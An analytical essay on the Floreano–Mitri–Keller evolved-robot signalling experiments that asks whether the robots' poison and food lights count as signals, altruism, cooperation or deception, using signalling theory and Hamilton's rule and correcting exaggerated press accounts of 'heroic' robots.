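# Whether cooperative signalling among simple robots is altruism or cooperation

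## Robots that warned each other of poison

In cooperative signalling, one robot emits a light, sound or other output that other robots detect, and the group does better at its task as a result. Engineers can program this behaviour directly. It can also arise through artificial evolution, which copies, mixes and randomly alters the control programs of the best-scoring robots over many generations.

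In 2007 Dario Floreano, Sara Mitri and Stéphane Magnenat, of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and the biologist Laurent Keller, of the University of Lausanne, published an experiment with robots that searched an arena for "food" and could switch on a blue light. In some populations the robots came to light up near "poison", and other robots avoided the light. A popular magazine described the signalling robots as heroes that died for their companions. Scientists have used the words "cooperation" and "altruism" for the results of such experiments, but the words have different meanings.

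The researchers wanted to know how communication originates. A sender gains nothing from a signal that nobody responds to, and a receiver cannot evolve a response to a signal that does not exist, so it is unclear how either the signal or the response could evolve first. Mitri points out in her doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), that signals also leave no fossils. Biologists could in principle breed a social species for hundreds of generations and observe it, but highly social animals reproduce slowly and do badly in laboratories, so robots were a convenient substitute.

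### The arena and the controller

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, describe a square arena three metres on a side, with ten robots at random starting points and two objects towards opposite corners. Both objects glowed red and were visible from anywhere in the arena. The researchers put grey paper under the object they designated as food and black paper under the one they designated as poison. A robot could tell the objects apart only by driving onto the paper, where a sensor on its underside could read the colour. It then had information that would have saved the others a trip, and it could pass this on by lighting up a translucent ring around its body in blue.

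Each trial lasted one minute, divided into 1,200 cycles of 50 milliseconds. In each cycle, a robot gained one point if its ground sensor detected food and lost one point if it detected poison. Robots lost no points for producing the light. Each colony of ten robots went through ten trials. A robot's performance was its total points, and a colony's performance was the average over its ten members.

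The controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement and light. These robots used a very small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. Every input was connected to every output by a connection of adjustable strength, called a weight, for a total of 30 weights. Eight of the inputs came from a camera with an all-round view. The camera image was divided into four sections, and each section had one input for the amount of red and one for the amount of blue. The other two inputs came from the ground sensor. The poison input jumped to 1 when the robot touched the black paper, and after the robot left, the value was multiplied by 0.95 every cycle. The food input worked the same way on the grey paper.

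To compute each output, the network multiplied each input by its weight, added up the ten products and passed the sum through the function tanh, which converts any number to a value between −1 and 1. Two outputs drove the left and right tracks, forwards if positive and backwards if negative. The third output turned the light on whenever its value was above zero.

An invented example shows how little a "warning" requires. Suppose the weight from the poison input to the light is 0.9, the weight from one of the red inputs is −0.5, that red input reads 0.3, and everything else is at zero. Away from the poison, the sum is −0.15 and the light stays off. On the black paper, the sum is 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 and the light goes on. If the robot then drives away and the red reading stays the same, the poison input takes 35 cycles to fade enough for the sum to drop below zero, so the light stays on for another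 1.75 seconds. Avoidance is just as simple, since blue in one section of the view only has to speed up one track relative to the other for the robot to turn away from the source.

None of a robot's ten inputs identified other robots. It could detect a colony-mate only as an amount of blue light or as an obstacle in front of the red glow, so it could not tell a clone from a stranger. The weights stayed fixed while a robot was running, so no individual robot learned anything, although press accounts regularly describe the robots as "learning" to communicate.

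### Selection between generations

The robots' weights changed only between generations. At first every weight was random, and the robots drove about in no useful way. Eight bits encoded each weight, giving 256 possible values between −1 and 1, and the resulting string of 240 bits served as the robot's genome. A population consisted of 1,000 robots in 100 colonies of ten. After the trials the procedure selected 200 robots, paired their genomes at random, and in 5 per cent of cases cut the two strings at a random point and exchanged the ends. It kept one string from each pair and gave every bit in it a 1 per cent chance of mutation, or an average of two to three bits per genome. The new robots replaced the old ones, and the cycle ran for 500 generations. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes these steps as the general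 method of evolutionary robotics, a field that took shape in the early 1990s.

The researchers varied relatedness and the level of selection. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more genetically similar the members of a group are than random members of the population. Some colonies were made of ten clones (r = 1) and others of ten robots drawn at random (r = 0). Under individual-level selection, the researchers copied the 200 robots with the best individual scores, regardless of colony. Under colony-level selection, they copied all the robots in the 20 colonies with the best average performance, including any that had scored badly.

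The experiment varies these settings because they determine whether one robot's points help to spread another robot's controller. Points don't help in this way when unrelated robots compete individually, because a colony-mate that scores well is a rival for a place among the 200. When selection is based on the colony average, a point counts the same whichever member earns it. In a colony of clones, every member runs the same controller, so a high score for any of them helps to spread the controller they all share.

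Two kinds of colony and two levels of selection give four treatments. The researchers ran each treatment 20 times from new random controllers, and another 20 times with the blue lights disabled as a control. The 160 runs involved about 80 million robots, each foraging for ten minutes, which is far too many to test in hardware. Evolution took place in a simulator that modelled the physics of the real robots. The researchers then loaded evolved controllers into real robots, and report that these behaved as the simulated ones had. All the scores below come from the simulation.

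### What evolved

Even without lights, the robots became good foragers. In every treatment more than half of them found the food within the first 30 seconds of a trial, though performance differed between treatments. *Evolving Robotspeak* (Zimmer 2007), a careful report for a general audience, gives rounded scores for these control runs, and Mitri gives the percentage by which working lights raised or lowered performance. The last column below, from Floreano and colleagues, shows how much of the time a robot detecting poison had its light on, in the replicates where robots signalled near the poison.

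| Colony and level of selection | Score without lights | Change with lights | Light on while detecting poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, colony-level | about 200 | +14.1% | 82.3% |
| Clones, individual-level | about 170 | +16.7% | 18.3% |
| Unrelated, colony-level | about 120 | +7.1% | 24.0% |
| Unrelated, individual-level | about 160 | −4.7% | no figure |

Zimmer credits kinship and a kind of politeness at the food for the rise from 160 to 170 in the scores without lights, but Floreano and colleagues found no significant difference between the two treatments with individual-level selection (p = 0.39). They attribute the variation among the control runs to how efficiently each scheme selects. The poor result for unrelated robots under colony-level selection fits that explanation, because when ten different controllers share a colony, the bad ones get copied along with the good.

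The main result is the effect of the lights, which was statistically significant in all four treatments. The lights helped colonies in every treatment except the one that combined unrelated robots with individual-level selection.

Two signalling systems evolved among clones under colony-level selection. In 12 of the 20 replicates, the robots lit up mainly near the food, and blue light attracted the others. In the remaining eight, they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those eight, blue light repelled the others. Floreano and colleagues measured sending and responding separately. Their supplement defines the sending score as the share of time with the light on near the food minus the share near the poison, so a colony that lit up only at the poison would score −1. To measure responding, they placed a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its light on and checked after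 ten time steps whether it had moved closer or further away, repeating the test four times for each robot. Sending and responding evolved to match each other, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two measures across the 20 replicates.

The food system worked better. Replicates that used it averaged 259.6 points, against 197.0 for those that signalled poison. Floreano and colleagues suggest that a robot at the food can keep its light on for as long as it feeds, and that the blue remains visible when the bodies of feeding robots hide the red glow. On the scale that Mitri uses, where 1 would mean a whole trial on the food and −1 a whole trial on the poison, the two averages are 0.43 and 0.33. (The two sets of figures agree only if a trial has 600 cycles. Both texts give 1,200. The comparison between the two systems is unaffected, but the raw points are safer as relative scores than as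 counts of cycles.)

The robots that warned of poison became famous, but press accounts missed that they seem to have done no better than robots that could not signal at all. Weighted 12 to 8, the two averages give about 235 points for the treatment as a whole. If that is 14.1 per cent more than the colonies without lights scored, those colonies scored about 206, close to Zimmer's figure of 200. The replicates with poison warnings averaged 197.0, so the treatment's gain seems to have come from the replicates that signalled food. The researchers did not separately test the poison-warning replicates against the colonies without lights. The comparison also does not show that the warnings were useless, since a population that had come to rely on them might have done even worse if its lights had failed.

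Over the last 200 generations, no population of clones under colony-level selection switched from one signalling system to the other. Among robots that avoid blue light, a mutant that lit up at the food would drive its colony-mates away from it, and a mutant drawn to blue light would head for the poison, so a population that signalled poison would have to score lower before it could reach the better system.

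The other treatments that gained from the lights produced the same two signalling systems, but the poison warning was much weaker. Robots that detected poison had their lights on 18.3 per cent of the time among clones under individual-level selection and 24.0 per cent among unrelated robots under colony-level selection, compared with 82.3 per cent among clones under colony-level selection. The weaker warning was easier to lose. In the last 200 generations, three replicates of the clones under individual-level selection and one of the unrelated robots under colony-level selection switched from signalling poison to signalling food.

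Unrelated robots under individual-level selection instead tended to light up when they were far from the food, in all 20 replicates. The light still attracted other robots in 17 of the 20, although one would expect them to start ignoring or avoiding it. Floreano and colleagues suggest that the robots at first flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, more of them gathered around it, so blue light became more common there and controllers that steered towards blue did well. A robot that lit up elsewhere would then have drawn competitors away from a food source with room for only eight of the ten. Consistent with this, the attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations. The colonies scored 4.7 per cent lower than colonies with no lights. The 2007 paper describes the robots' behaviour as deceptive signalling. Mitri later concluded that the robots were concealing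 information about the food and had not evolved to deceive, but *Robots evolve to deceive one another* (Yong, 2009) still described the follow-up study in the older terms.

### The heroes of *Discover* magazine

Most people who have heard of these robots know them from a short item in the American magazine *Discover*. Abrams (2008), in *80. Robots Evolve And Learn How to Lie*, correctly outlines the experiment, with its 30 "genes", food and poison, communication in most conditions and cheating in one. Other sites copied Abrams's claim that some robots were "veritable heroes" that "signaled danger and died to save other robots."

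Nothing in the published experiment corresponds to a death. A robot on the black paper lost one point per cycle, but Floreano and colleagues describe no rule that removed it from the trial, slowed it down or stopped it from driving to the food and earning the points back. At the end of a generation, new robots replaced all 1,000 old ones, whatever their scores. A low score only made a controller less likely to leave copies. Their supplement on how they measured performance, signalling and the response to light mentions no deaths or sacrifice either.

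The batteries in the magazine's account, which food recharged and poison drained, are also missing from the paper. Floreano and Keller describe a separate experiment in which a single robot had to return to a nest to recharge its battery. The two experiments may have been mixed up.

The journalist, Abrams, is not solely to blame, because the comparison with a self-sacrificing alarm call came from one of the experimenters. Abrams quotes Floreano as saying of the set-up, "if you eat poison, you die", and as comparing the robots to an animal that cries out at the sight of a predator and gets eaten while the others escape. Floreano said he had never expected to see this in robots, but the published data contain no sacrifice of that kind. He may have been explaining what the points stood for in nature, where an animal that eats poison does die, or he may have been thinking of a run that the paper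 leaves out. It is unclear from the quotations which he meant.

In the data, a robot on black paper with its light on loses points while others turn away. It loses those points because it is on the poison, and would lose them just as fast with its light off. Calling this heroism would require evidence that the robot gave something up by signalling, for example that it stayed on the poison longer to keep its light on. The 82.3 per cent figure does not provide that evidence, because it is a share of the time spent detecting poison and does not measure how long that time was.

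Other retellings were less accurate. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) said that robots that failed to find food "died off", and that clans misled "outsiders" introduced by the researchers. The researchers introduced no outsiders. Colonies of clones and colonies of unrelated robots evolved in separate runs, and no controller could recognise an outsider. Gizmodo said the robots were lying about the poison and "sending opponents to their doom". *Evolution of altruistic cooperation and communication in robot societies*, a post on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, reprinted the passage about heroes as an example of evolved altruism, though its author acknowledged not having access to the paper. A year before *Discover*, Zimmer had described the robots as winning and losing points, without mentioning heroes or deaths, and added that they had no code of honour in their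 heads, only shared instructions.

Researchers as well as journalists have called the robots' signalling altruistic. In the 2007 paper, the researchers use the term "cooperative communication", and "altruism" appears only in the title of a work they cite. Three years later, however, Floreano and Keller themselves used the term "altruistic communication" for the experiments in which robots revealed where the food was. They reasoned that a crowd at the food harms the robot that attracts it. It is less clear whether warning others of the poison harmed the sender.

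Part of the disagreement is over the word "altruism". It may refer to an act's effect, when the act leaves the one who performs it worse off and someone else better off, or to its motive, when someone helps because they want another to fare well. The points and the copied genomes are evidence about the effect, but a motive would have to be found in a network of 30 weights.

We first need to establish whether these robots' lights were signals at all, whether lighting up put them at a disadvantage, and whether the result should be called altruism, cooperation, or neither. We can then ask what this implies about more capable agents, which can change their behaviour within a single lifetime and may help for reasons that a controller this small could not represent.

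## When a light counts as a signal

A blue light can change what other robots do without being a signal. Many biologists follow the definition in John Maynard Smith and David Harper's *Animal Signals* (2003). An act or structure is a signal if it alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. A cue also gives others useful information, but it did not evolve to do so. Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, gives the example of a scavenging bird that sees food and flies down to eat it. Other birds notice and follow. The first bird would have landed even if no other birds were watching, so its landing is a cue.

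Under this definition, whether a light is a signal depends on its history, so two lights can look the same and have the same effect when only one of them is a signal. Biologists usually have to infer an animal's history from living species, whereas researchers who evolve robots can record every generation. The definition also applies to agents that learn, if we replace "evolved" with "learned".

### Signalling as manipulation

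Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed a different view in 1978. For them, signalling occurs when selection has favoured an actor's behaviour because it changes what another animal does, to the actor's advantage, whether the other animal gains or loses. An animal has to use its own muscles to move earth or water, but it can get other animals to use theirs, because they sense certain stimuli and respond predictably. A male frog sits still and croaks, and the females come to him. The lure of an angler fish, which looks like a worm and draws small fish towards its mouth, also counts as a signal on this view. It fits Maynard Smith and Harper's definition less well, because the small fish evolved their response for catching worms.

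Critics objected that this treated receivers as passive, and in 1984 Krebs and Dawkins revised the theory. Selection also favours receivers that see through exaggeration, so Krebs and Dawkins expected an arms race where interests conflict, with senders becoming more insistent and receivers more sceptical. Where both sides gain, they expected signals to evolve to take as little effort as possible.

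Noble combines the two approaches by asking separately about the sender's behaviour and the receiver's response.

| Did the sender's behaviour evolve to affect the receiver? | Did the response evolve for such occasions? | Noble's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Accidental influence | A pig digging for truffles frightens a mole |
| Yes | No | Manipulation | An angler fish's lure attracts small fish |
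| No | Yes | Exploitation | Birds follow another bird to food |
| Yes | Yes | Proper signalling | Bees fly to nectar after a hive-mate's dance |

Suppose a robot that flashes its blue light at random happens to be standing on the food. Under Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, the light is a cue rather than a signal, because selection has not yet shaped when the robot flashes. If the other robots have evolved to steer towards blue light, they are exploiting the cue. The light is not a signal under Dawkins and Krebs's 1978 definition either, and among unrelated competitors, flashing harms the robot by attracting others to the food.

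Clones are a harder case. In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins defined a signal by its effect alone, as an action that raises an individual's fitness by altering the behaviour of others. A clone that flashes at random while on the food helps other robots with the same controller, so its flash would be a signal as soon as another robot responded, before selection had acted on the flashing. Noble makes the same objection with his scavenging bird, whose landing would become a signal if its followers happened to be relatives. Maynard Smith and Harper avoid this result by requiring that the behaviour evolved because of its effect.

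### Robots that stopped giving away the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed a cue from its first appearance. They used unrelated robots under individual-level selection, the treatment in which lights had lowered performance in the 2007 study. The arena was the same, but the network was slightly larger, with 33 weights. They ran 20 replicates for 500 generations.

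In one version of the experiment, the robots had no control over their lights. Each light came on at random half of the time, wherever the robot was. Robots that found the food stayed there, so more and more of the flashing took place around it. From the third generation onwards, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere in the arena, and after the ninth generation the robots were steering towards blue light. The light had become a useful cue to where the food was, although no robot was using it to signal.

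To measure how useful the light was, the researchers divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them by the amount of blue. They then calculated the proportion of times the food lay in the bluest quarter, the second bluest and so on, giving p₁ to p₄. The Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures the remaining uncertainty about the direction of the food. It reaches its maximum of 1.39 when the food is equally likely to lie in any quarter. The information index, I = (1.39 − H) / 1.39, runs from 0 for a useless light to 1 for a perfect guide. For example, if the food lay in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the others 16 per cent of the time, I would be 0.12.

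In the other version, the network controlled the light, and flashing could evolve along with everything else. The robots again began by flashing about half the time everywhere. As they gathered at the food, the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. But space at the food was limited and robots sometimes pushed each other away from it, so a robot that flashed there attracted competitors. Selection reduced the flashing, most of all near the food. The index fell steeply until about generation 46, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to flash near the food than near the poison.

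By the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of the robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. Blue light repelled 32.6 per cent of the receivers, while 36.1 per cent were attracted to it more than twice as strongly as the average. Yong described this group as "strongly drawn" to the light, which overstates the result. The average response was only 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a robot could belong to the group with a score just above 0.1.

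### Why some information remained

The light still carried some information about where the food was, and Mitri and colleagues explain why selection did not remove it. Lighting up at the food loses a robot points only if other robots respond. As the light became less informative, steering towards it brought fewer points, and the robots' attraction to it weakened. A robot that lit up at the food then attracted fewer rivals and lost fewer points, so selection against lighting up there weakened too. Mutation kept producing robots that lit up at the food, and after 50 to 100 generations it was adding them about as fast as selection removed them.

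The timing supports this account. Attraction to blue light rose until generation 36 and then declined until about generation 200, after the information had begun to fall. The direct evidence is weaker. The pressure to go dark near the food increased with the robots' response to blue, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 replicates.

The researchers also cut the rates of mutation and crossover to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards. The frequency of lighting up near the food fell from 0.12 to 0.08, as expected if mutation had been sustaining it. The information carried by the lights did not fall significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and more of them gathered at the food. The food's paper disc covered only 2.4 per cent of the floor, and a crowd in so small an area can produce noticeable blue light even if each robot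 seldom lights up. Selection could change when the robots used their lights, but it also favoured the crowding that made the lights informative.

Mitri and colleagues describe the process as the evolution of a cue into a signal that carries little information. On a strict reading of Maynard Smith and Harper, this description only half fits. Going dark at the food did evolve because of its effect on other robots, but those robots had evolved no response to darkness and detected nothing. Going dark is therefore more like a moth's camouflage, which Noble classes as manipulation. The light that remained was still a cue, since no robot gained by producing it.

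### What the poison light means

The poison light of the 2007 experiment is more plausibly a signal. Sending and responding matched across the replicates, which would be a strange coincidence if the response had played no part in the evolution of the light. This is evidence that the warnings evolved because of their effect, although one might doubt it because they brought no clear gain over colonies without lights. In the one replicate of clones under colony-level selection where robots lit up near the poison and the others did not avoid them, the light was not a warning signal, even though the senders behaved in much the same way.

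If the light is a signal, we can ask what it means. Philosophers study this with a game that David Lewis described in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later put into evolutionary form. A sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, which initially has no meaning. A receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players earn a point if the receiver performs it.

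With two states, two signals and two acts, the sender and receiver each have four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. Only two pairs succeed in both states. In one, the sender lights up at the poison and stays dark at the food, and the receiver avoids light and approaches darkness. In the other, both do the reverse. Neither pair is better, so which one becomes established is a matter of chance. The robots evolved similar versions of both pairs, but the one that signalled food scored higher, and a robot with its light off was nearly invisible to the others.

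Perfect signalling is unusual, so suppose that the receiver is approaching a red object with another robot beside it, and that food and poison are equally likely. The sender has its light on 80 per cent of the time at the poison, close to the 82.3 per cent of the clones under colony-level selection, and 10 per cent of the time at the food, a figure invented for the example. The probability of poison, given the light, is

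(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

Without the light it is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 ≈ 0.18.

The light therefore raises the probability of poison from 0.50 to 0.89, and its absence lowers it to 0.18. A receiver that avoids light and approaches darkness chooses correctly 85 per cent of the time, while one that ignores the light does so 50 per cent of the time. If the sender lit up at the poison only 20 per cent of the time, roughly as in the treatments with weak warnings, the probability of poison would be 0.67 with the light and 0.47 without it. The receiver would then be right only 55 per cent of the time.

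These probabilities measure how much an observer who knows the sender's habits can learn from the light. The receiving robot calculates nothing and only turns away from blue. We also can't tell from the probabilities whether the light means "poison here", a report, or "keep away", an instruction, because in both cases the light would come on at the poison and other robots would avoid it.

To tell whether a light means "keep away" or "poison here", we would need a system in which states and acts do not correspond one to one. If the same light came on for poison, fire and deep water, and receivers always retreated, "keep away" would be the better translation. If receivers responded to the light in different ways, for example if a thirsty robot avoided the place while a robot that cleaned up poison drove towards it, "poison here" would be better, because the receivers would share information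 but act on it differently. The 2007 robots did not use the light in such varied ways. Their other inputs could change how sharply they turned, but the network could not store the location of the poison for a later decision.

The history of selection can show whether a particular use of a signal is a mistake. Noble discusses the alarm bark that vervet monkeys give for leopards. If a monkey once gives the same bark for a hyena, we could conclude that the bark means "leopard or hyena", but then no bark could ever be a mistake. Noble follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who looks for the occasions on which the call helped its users' ancestors. The bark helped them when there were leopards, so the bark for the hyena is a false alarm. Similarly, if a robot's light stays on for a second after the robot leaves the black paper, it is an outdated poison signal and does not mean "poison or bare floor".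 But the occasions that favoured the light involved both poison and a retreat from it, so history cannot show whether the light reports poison or instructs other robots to retreat. Noble translates a signal from another simulation as both a report and an instruction, roughly "I have this kind of prey here, please help me in this way".

### Whether the robots deceived each other

Researchers and journalists have described the unrelated robots, which lit up away from the food, as deceiving one another. On a functional definition, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and evolved because misleading the receiver benefits the sender. The angler fish's lure meets this definition even if the fish thinks nothing. The lure works because small fish usually benefit from approaching things that look like worms, and Noble quotes Maynard Smith and Harper's remark that worms far outnumber lures.

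Floreano and colleagues similarly explained the lights in the 2007 experiments as exploiting other robots' attraction to blue. This counts as functional deception only if selection favoured lighting up away from the food because it misled others. The 2009 results point instead to concealment. Lighting decreased overall, and most near the food. If the robots had been evolving to lure rivals away, we would expect those far from the food to light up more than they had at the start. The robots were also still slightly attracted to blue in the last generation, which would be odd if following it regularly made them miss food.

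The lower scores of colonies with lights in 2007 still favour the older interpretation. Pure concealment should leave a colony about as well off as one with no lights, but following lights to the wrong places would lower its score. The lights may have misled some robots as a side effect of robots going dark at the food. That would not count as deception even on the functional definition, because the lights would not have evolved to mislead.

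Other definitions of deception require an intention to create a false belief. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's orders of intentionality, a first-order agent has beliefs and desires about the world, such as wanting food, and a second-order agent also has beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. Deliberate deception needs at least the second order, because the deceiver wants someone else to believe something false. Dennett describes a man who sits quietly in his office and ignores a knock so that the visitor will think he is out. A robot that sat on the food with its light off had much the same effect, but it had no input that identified other robots, let alone a way to represent their beliefs.

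The robots therefore do not meet the intentional definition, and the evidence for deception under the functional one is thin. The functional definition is still more useful for agents this simple. Noble points out that reserving the term "communication" for agents with such complex intentions would exclude a microbe that had evolved to send something and another that had evolved to respond. More complex agents may satisfy both definitions, but finding out whether they do takes behavioural tests that would be pointless on a network of 33 weights.

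### Whether simulations build in their conclusions

In Lewis's game, both players earn a point when communication succeeds, and many early simulations adopted the same rule. Noble and Cliff (1996), in *On Simulating the Evolution of Communication*, complained that such work is often circular, because researchers design a simulation to produce a phenomenon and then report it as a surprise. Their main example was a 1994 simulation by Bruce MacLennan and Gordon Burghardt, in which 100 simple agents each saw a situation hidden from the others and could post a symbol for them all to read. When another agent responded with the action that matched the sender's situation, both received a point. Noble later compared such results to drivers settling on one side of the road, which is unsurprising because they all gain by agreeing.

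Noble and Cliff also reran the simulation. Communication evolved again, but a rule that let agents learn from mistakes now slowed progress, whereas it had sped it up nearly fourfold in the original. In his thesis, Noble had the agents act in random rather than fixed order, and the rule became helpful again. A biologist could conclude little about learning from a result that depended on the order in which agents acted.

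Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, built a game that does not automatically reward both sides for communicating. The sender knows whether a hidden state, such as the presence of food, is "high" or "low". Signalling reduces the sender's fitness, and responding reduces the receiver's. If the receiver responds when the state is high, each player's fitness also changes by a separate amount, which can be positive or negative. In this model, signalling evolved only when it was in both players' interests. This makes the criticism more serious, because a researcher who rewards both sides for communicating has already supplied the condition that most needs explaining.

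The Lausanne experiments are partly open to this criticism. The researchers gave the robots a common interest by grouping clones into colonies and selecting whole colonies. But they awarded no points for communicating, and they varied the common interest across treatments. In the treatment without it, the lights reduced performance. No one could have predicted from the scoring rules that some populations would get stuck with the poorer of two signalling systems, or that competing robots would never completely stop revealing where the food was.

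Grim, St. Denis and Kokalis give a more direct reply in *Learning to Communicate*. They placed 4,096 small neural networks on a grid where food and predators drifted at random. Each network could open its mouth, hide, or make one of two sounds that only it and its eight neighbours heard. It gained points for being open when food arrived and lost points for failing to hide from a predator. Making a sound used energy and earned no points. From time to time, a standard learning algorithm partly trained each network on a sample of its most successful neighbour's responses. With some qualifications, communities emerged that used the sounds to signal food and predators.

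The scores in this simulation included no reward for communication, so the charge of circularity does not apply. Noble's result may still hold. Because networks learned from their neighbours' behaviour, a network that signalled was likely to end up among others that signalled, and their warnings could make up for what it lost by making sounds. The common interest would then have come from the layout of the grid.

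## Altruism measured by costs and benefits

Biologists decide whether a behaviour is altruistic by counting offspring, regardless of the animal's mental state. In *Social semantics*, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) classify social behaviours by their effects on the actor and the recipient, using a scheme that the biologist William Hamilton began in 1964.

| | Recipient leaves more offspring | Recipient leaves fewer offspring |
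|---|---|---|
| **Actor leaves more offspring** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor leaves fewer offspring** | Altruism | Spite |

West and colleagues count offspring over the actor's whole lifetime, so a loss today doesn't make an act altruistic if it brings a larger gain later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes a likely example in vampire bats. They regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and do so more readily for those that recently fed them. Robert Trivers called such exchanges "reciprocal altruism" in 1971. Measured over a lifetime, they are mutual benefit, because a bat that never shares will eventually go hungry.

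West and colleagues also count the actor's absolute number of offspring. An act that gives the actor one extra offspring and its neighbour three is mutual benefit, even though the neighbour gains more. They use "cooperation" for any behaviour that selection favours at least partly because it benefits the recipient. All altruism is cooperation in this sense, and so is some mutual benefit, so we can call a warning cooperative without settling whether it is altruistic.

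A robot's offspring are the new robots that receive copies of its controller. In the 2007 experiment, the 200 robots selected in each generation averaged about five offspring each, and the other 800 had none. Points affected a robot's number of offspring only by changing its chance of being selected.

### Hamilton's rule

Vervet monkeys that give alarm calls draw a predator's attention, while a monkey that keeps quiet benefits from others' calls without taking that risk. All else being equal, the quiet monkeys should leave more offspring until no callers remain. Hamilton argued that such altruism can persist because the monkeys that hear a call may carry the same gene for calling, and the gene can then spread through them.

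We can derive his rule by counting copies of a gene for warning. Let p be the proportion of the population that carries it. A carrier gives a warning, which costs it c offspring and gives a recipient b additional offspring. The number of copies changes in three ways:

- The actor carries the gene, so its loss removes c copies.
- The recipient has the gene through shared descent with probability r. Otherwise it is like a random member of the population and has the gene with probability p. Its gain therefore adds b[r + (1 − r)p] copies.
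- The population stays the same size, so the b − c additional offspring take the places of others. A proportion p of those others would have carried the gene, which removes p(b − c) copies.

Adding these together gives

−c + b[r + (1 − r)p] − p(b − c) = (1 − p)(rb − c).

As long as some of the population lacks the gene, 1 − p is positive, so the gene spreads when rb − c is above 0. Helping random members of the population doesn't help the gene spread, because they carry it no more often than the individuals they displace. Only the excess similarity, r, matters, and it is a half for full siblings and an eighth for full cousins.

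The derivation assumes that costs and benefits simply add up. If they don't, the threshold can depend on how common altruists are. In a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two altruists who meet have 11 offspring each, and two selfish individuals have 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish individual, the altruist has none and the selfish individual has 20. If we apply the same reasoning about r to these numbers, altruists can spread while rare if r is above 0.45, but need an r above 0.6 to keep spreading once common.

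Hamilton's rule doesn't require an animal to recognise its relatives. Those who benefit only need to be related to the actor, for example because relatives live near each other. The Lausanne robots couldn't recognise one another, but a robot in a colony of clones could only warn clones.

Here is an invented case. A robot stays on the black paper for one more second to keep its light on. At one point per cycle of 50 milliseconds, this costs it 20 points. The light turns each of the nine others away a quarter of a second sooner than they would otherwise have left, which saves them 5 points each, or 45 in total. If a point is worth the same number of offspring to whichever robot earns it, selection favours the warning when

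r × 45 − 20 > 0, or r > 20/45 ≈ 0.44.

Among clones, the result is 45 − 20 = 25, and the warning spreads. Among full siblings, it is 22.5 − 20 = 2.5, so the warning is only just worthwhile. Among unrelated robots, it is −20. The 2007 experiment used only clones and unrelated robots, and a later experiment on sharing food tested the degrees of relatedness in between.

The calculation depends on the assumption that points translate directly into offspring. In two of the four treatments they did not.

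### A verdict for each treatment

Floreano and colleagues did not place the poison warnings in the fourfold table or measure what a warning cost the robot that gave it, so the classifications below are inferences from their published selection procedure.

The robot that lost 20 points and saved its companions 45 has raised its colony's total by 25 points and the average by 2.5. Under colony-level selection, this makes the colony more likely to be among the best 20. If it is, the robot enters the pool on the same terms as the other nine, despite its low score. Its warning is therefore mutual benefit on the lifetime definition, because it has raised the robot's own expected number of offspring along with theirs.

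This is true even when the ten robots are unrelated, and it is consistent with Hamilton's rule. The calculation with r = 0 gave −20 because it measured the cost in points, but costs in Hamilton's rule are measured in offspring. Under colony-level selection, a robot that loses points has fewer offspring only if the colony's average falls. Here the average rises, so the true cost c is negative and selection favours the warning even without relatedness.

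Floreano and colleagues describe signalling food as potentially costly because it attracts competitors. This is a cost in the biological sense under individual-level selection, but under colony-level selection a robot that gave up its place at the food to a companion lost nothing as long as the place stayed occupied.

Under individual-level selection, the 20 lost points lower the robot's own chance of having offspring. If its companions are clones, the 45 points they gain improve the chances of nine identical controllers, so the controller can spread despite the sender's loss. This would be altruism in the strict biological sense, provided that the robot really lost something by warning the others.

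| Colony and level of selection | Scores that decide whether a robot has offspring | A warning that costs the sender points but raises the colony's total | Light on while detecting poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones, colony-level | The whole colony's | Mutual benefit | 82.3% |
| Unrelated, colony-level | The whole colony's | Mutual benefit | 24.0% |
| Clones, individual-level | Its own | Altruism, which selection can favour | 18.3% |
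| Unrelated, individual-level | Its own | Altruism, which selection works against | no figure |

The robots that warned most reliably, which the press called heroes, were in a treatment where a useful warning also benefited the sender. Warnings were rare among individually selected clones, where they could have been altruistic.

Altruistic warnings may have been rare because selection was less efficient, rather than because altruism is hard to evolve. Unrelated robots under colony-level selection warned nearly as seldom, even though warnings were mutually beneficial for them, and the same explanation may apply. In the altruism treatment, the researchers copied only the best fifth of individual robots, so a warning mattered only if it lifted some robot into that fifth, and a robot that had strayed near the poison was probably not close to qualifying. Under colony-level selection, every point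 counted towards the average. But where ten different controllers shared a colony, the other nine received the same credit as the one that warned, so selection could not easily single it out.

### What a free light could cost

Robots lost no points for producing light. Ten of the controller's 30 weights affected only the light and the other 20 affected only the tracks, so a mutation could improve a robot's signalling without making it steer worse. If warning others lowered a robot's score, it must have done so in some other way.

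A robot might have stayed on the poison longer to signal, as in the invented case. Nothing in the published data suggests this, and the robot would have had no need to stay, since the fading poison input could keep the light on for a while after it had left. A warning might also have increased crowding at the food, because robots that turned away from the poison would have reached the food sooner, but Floreano and colleagues didn't measure this.

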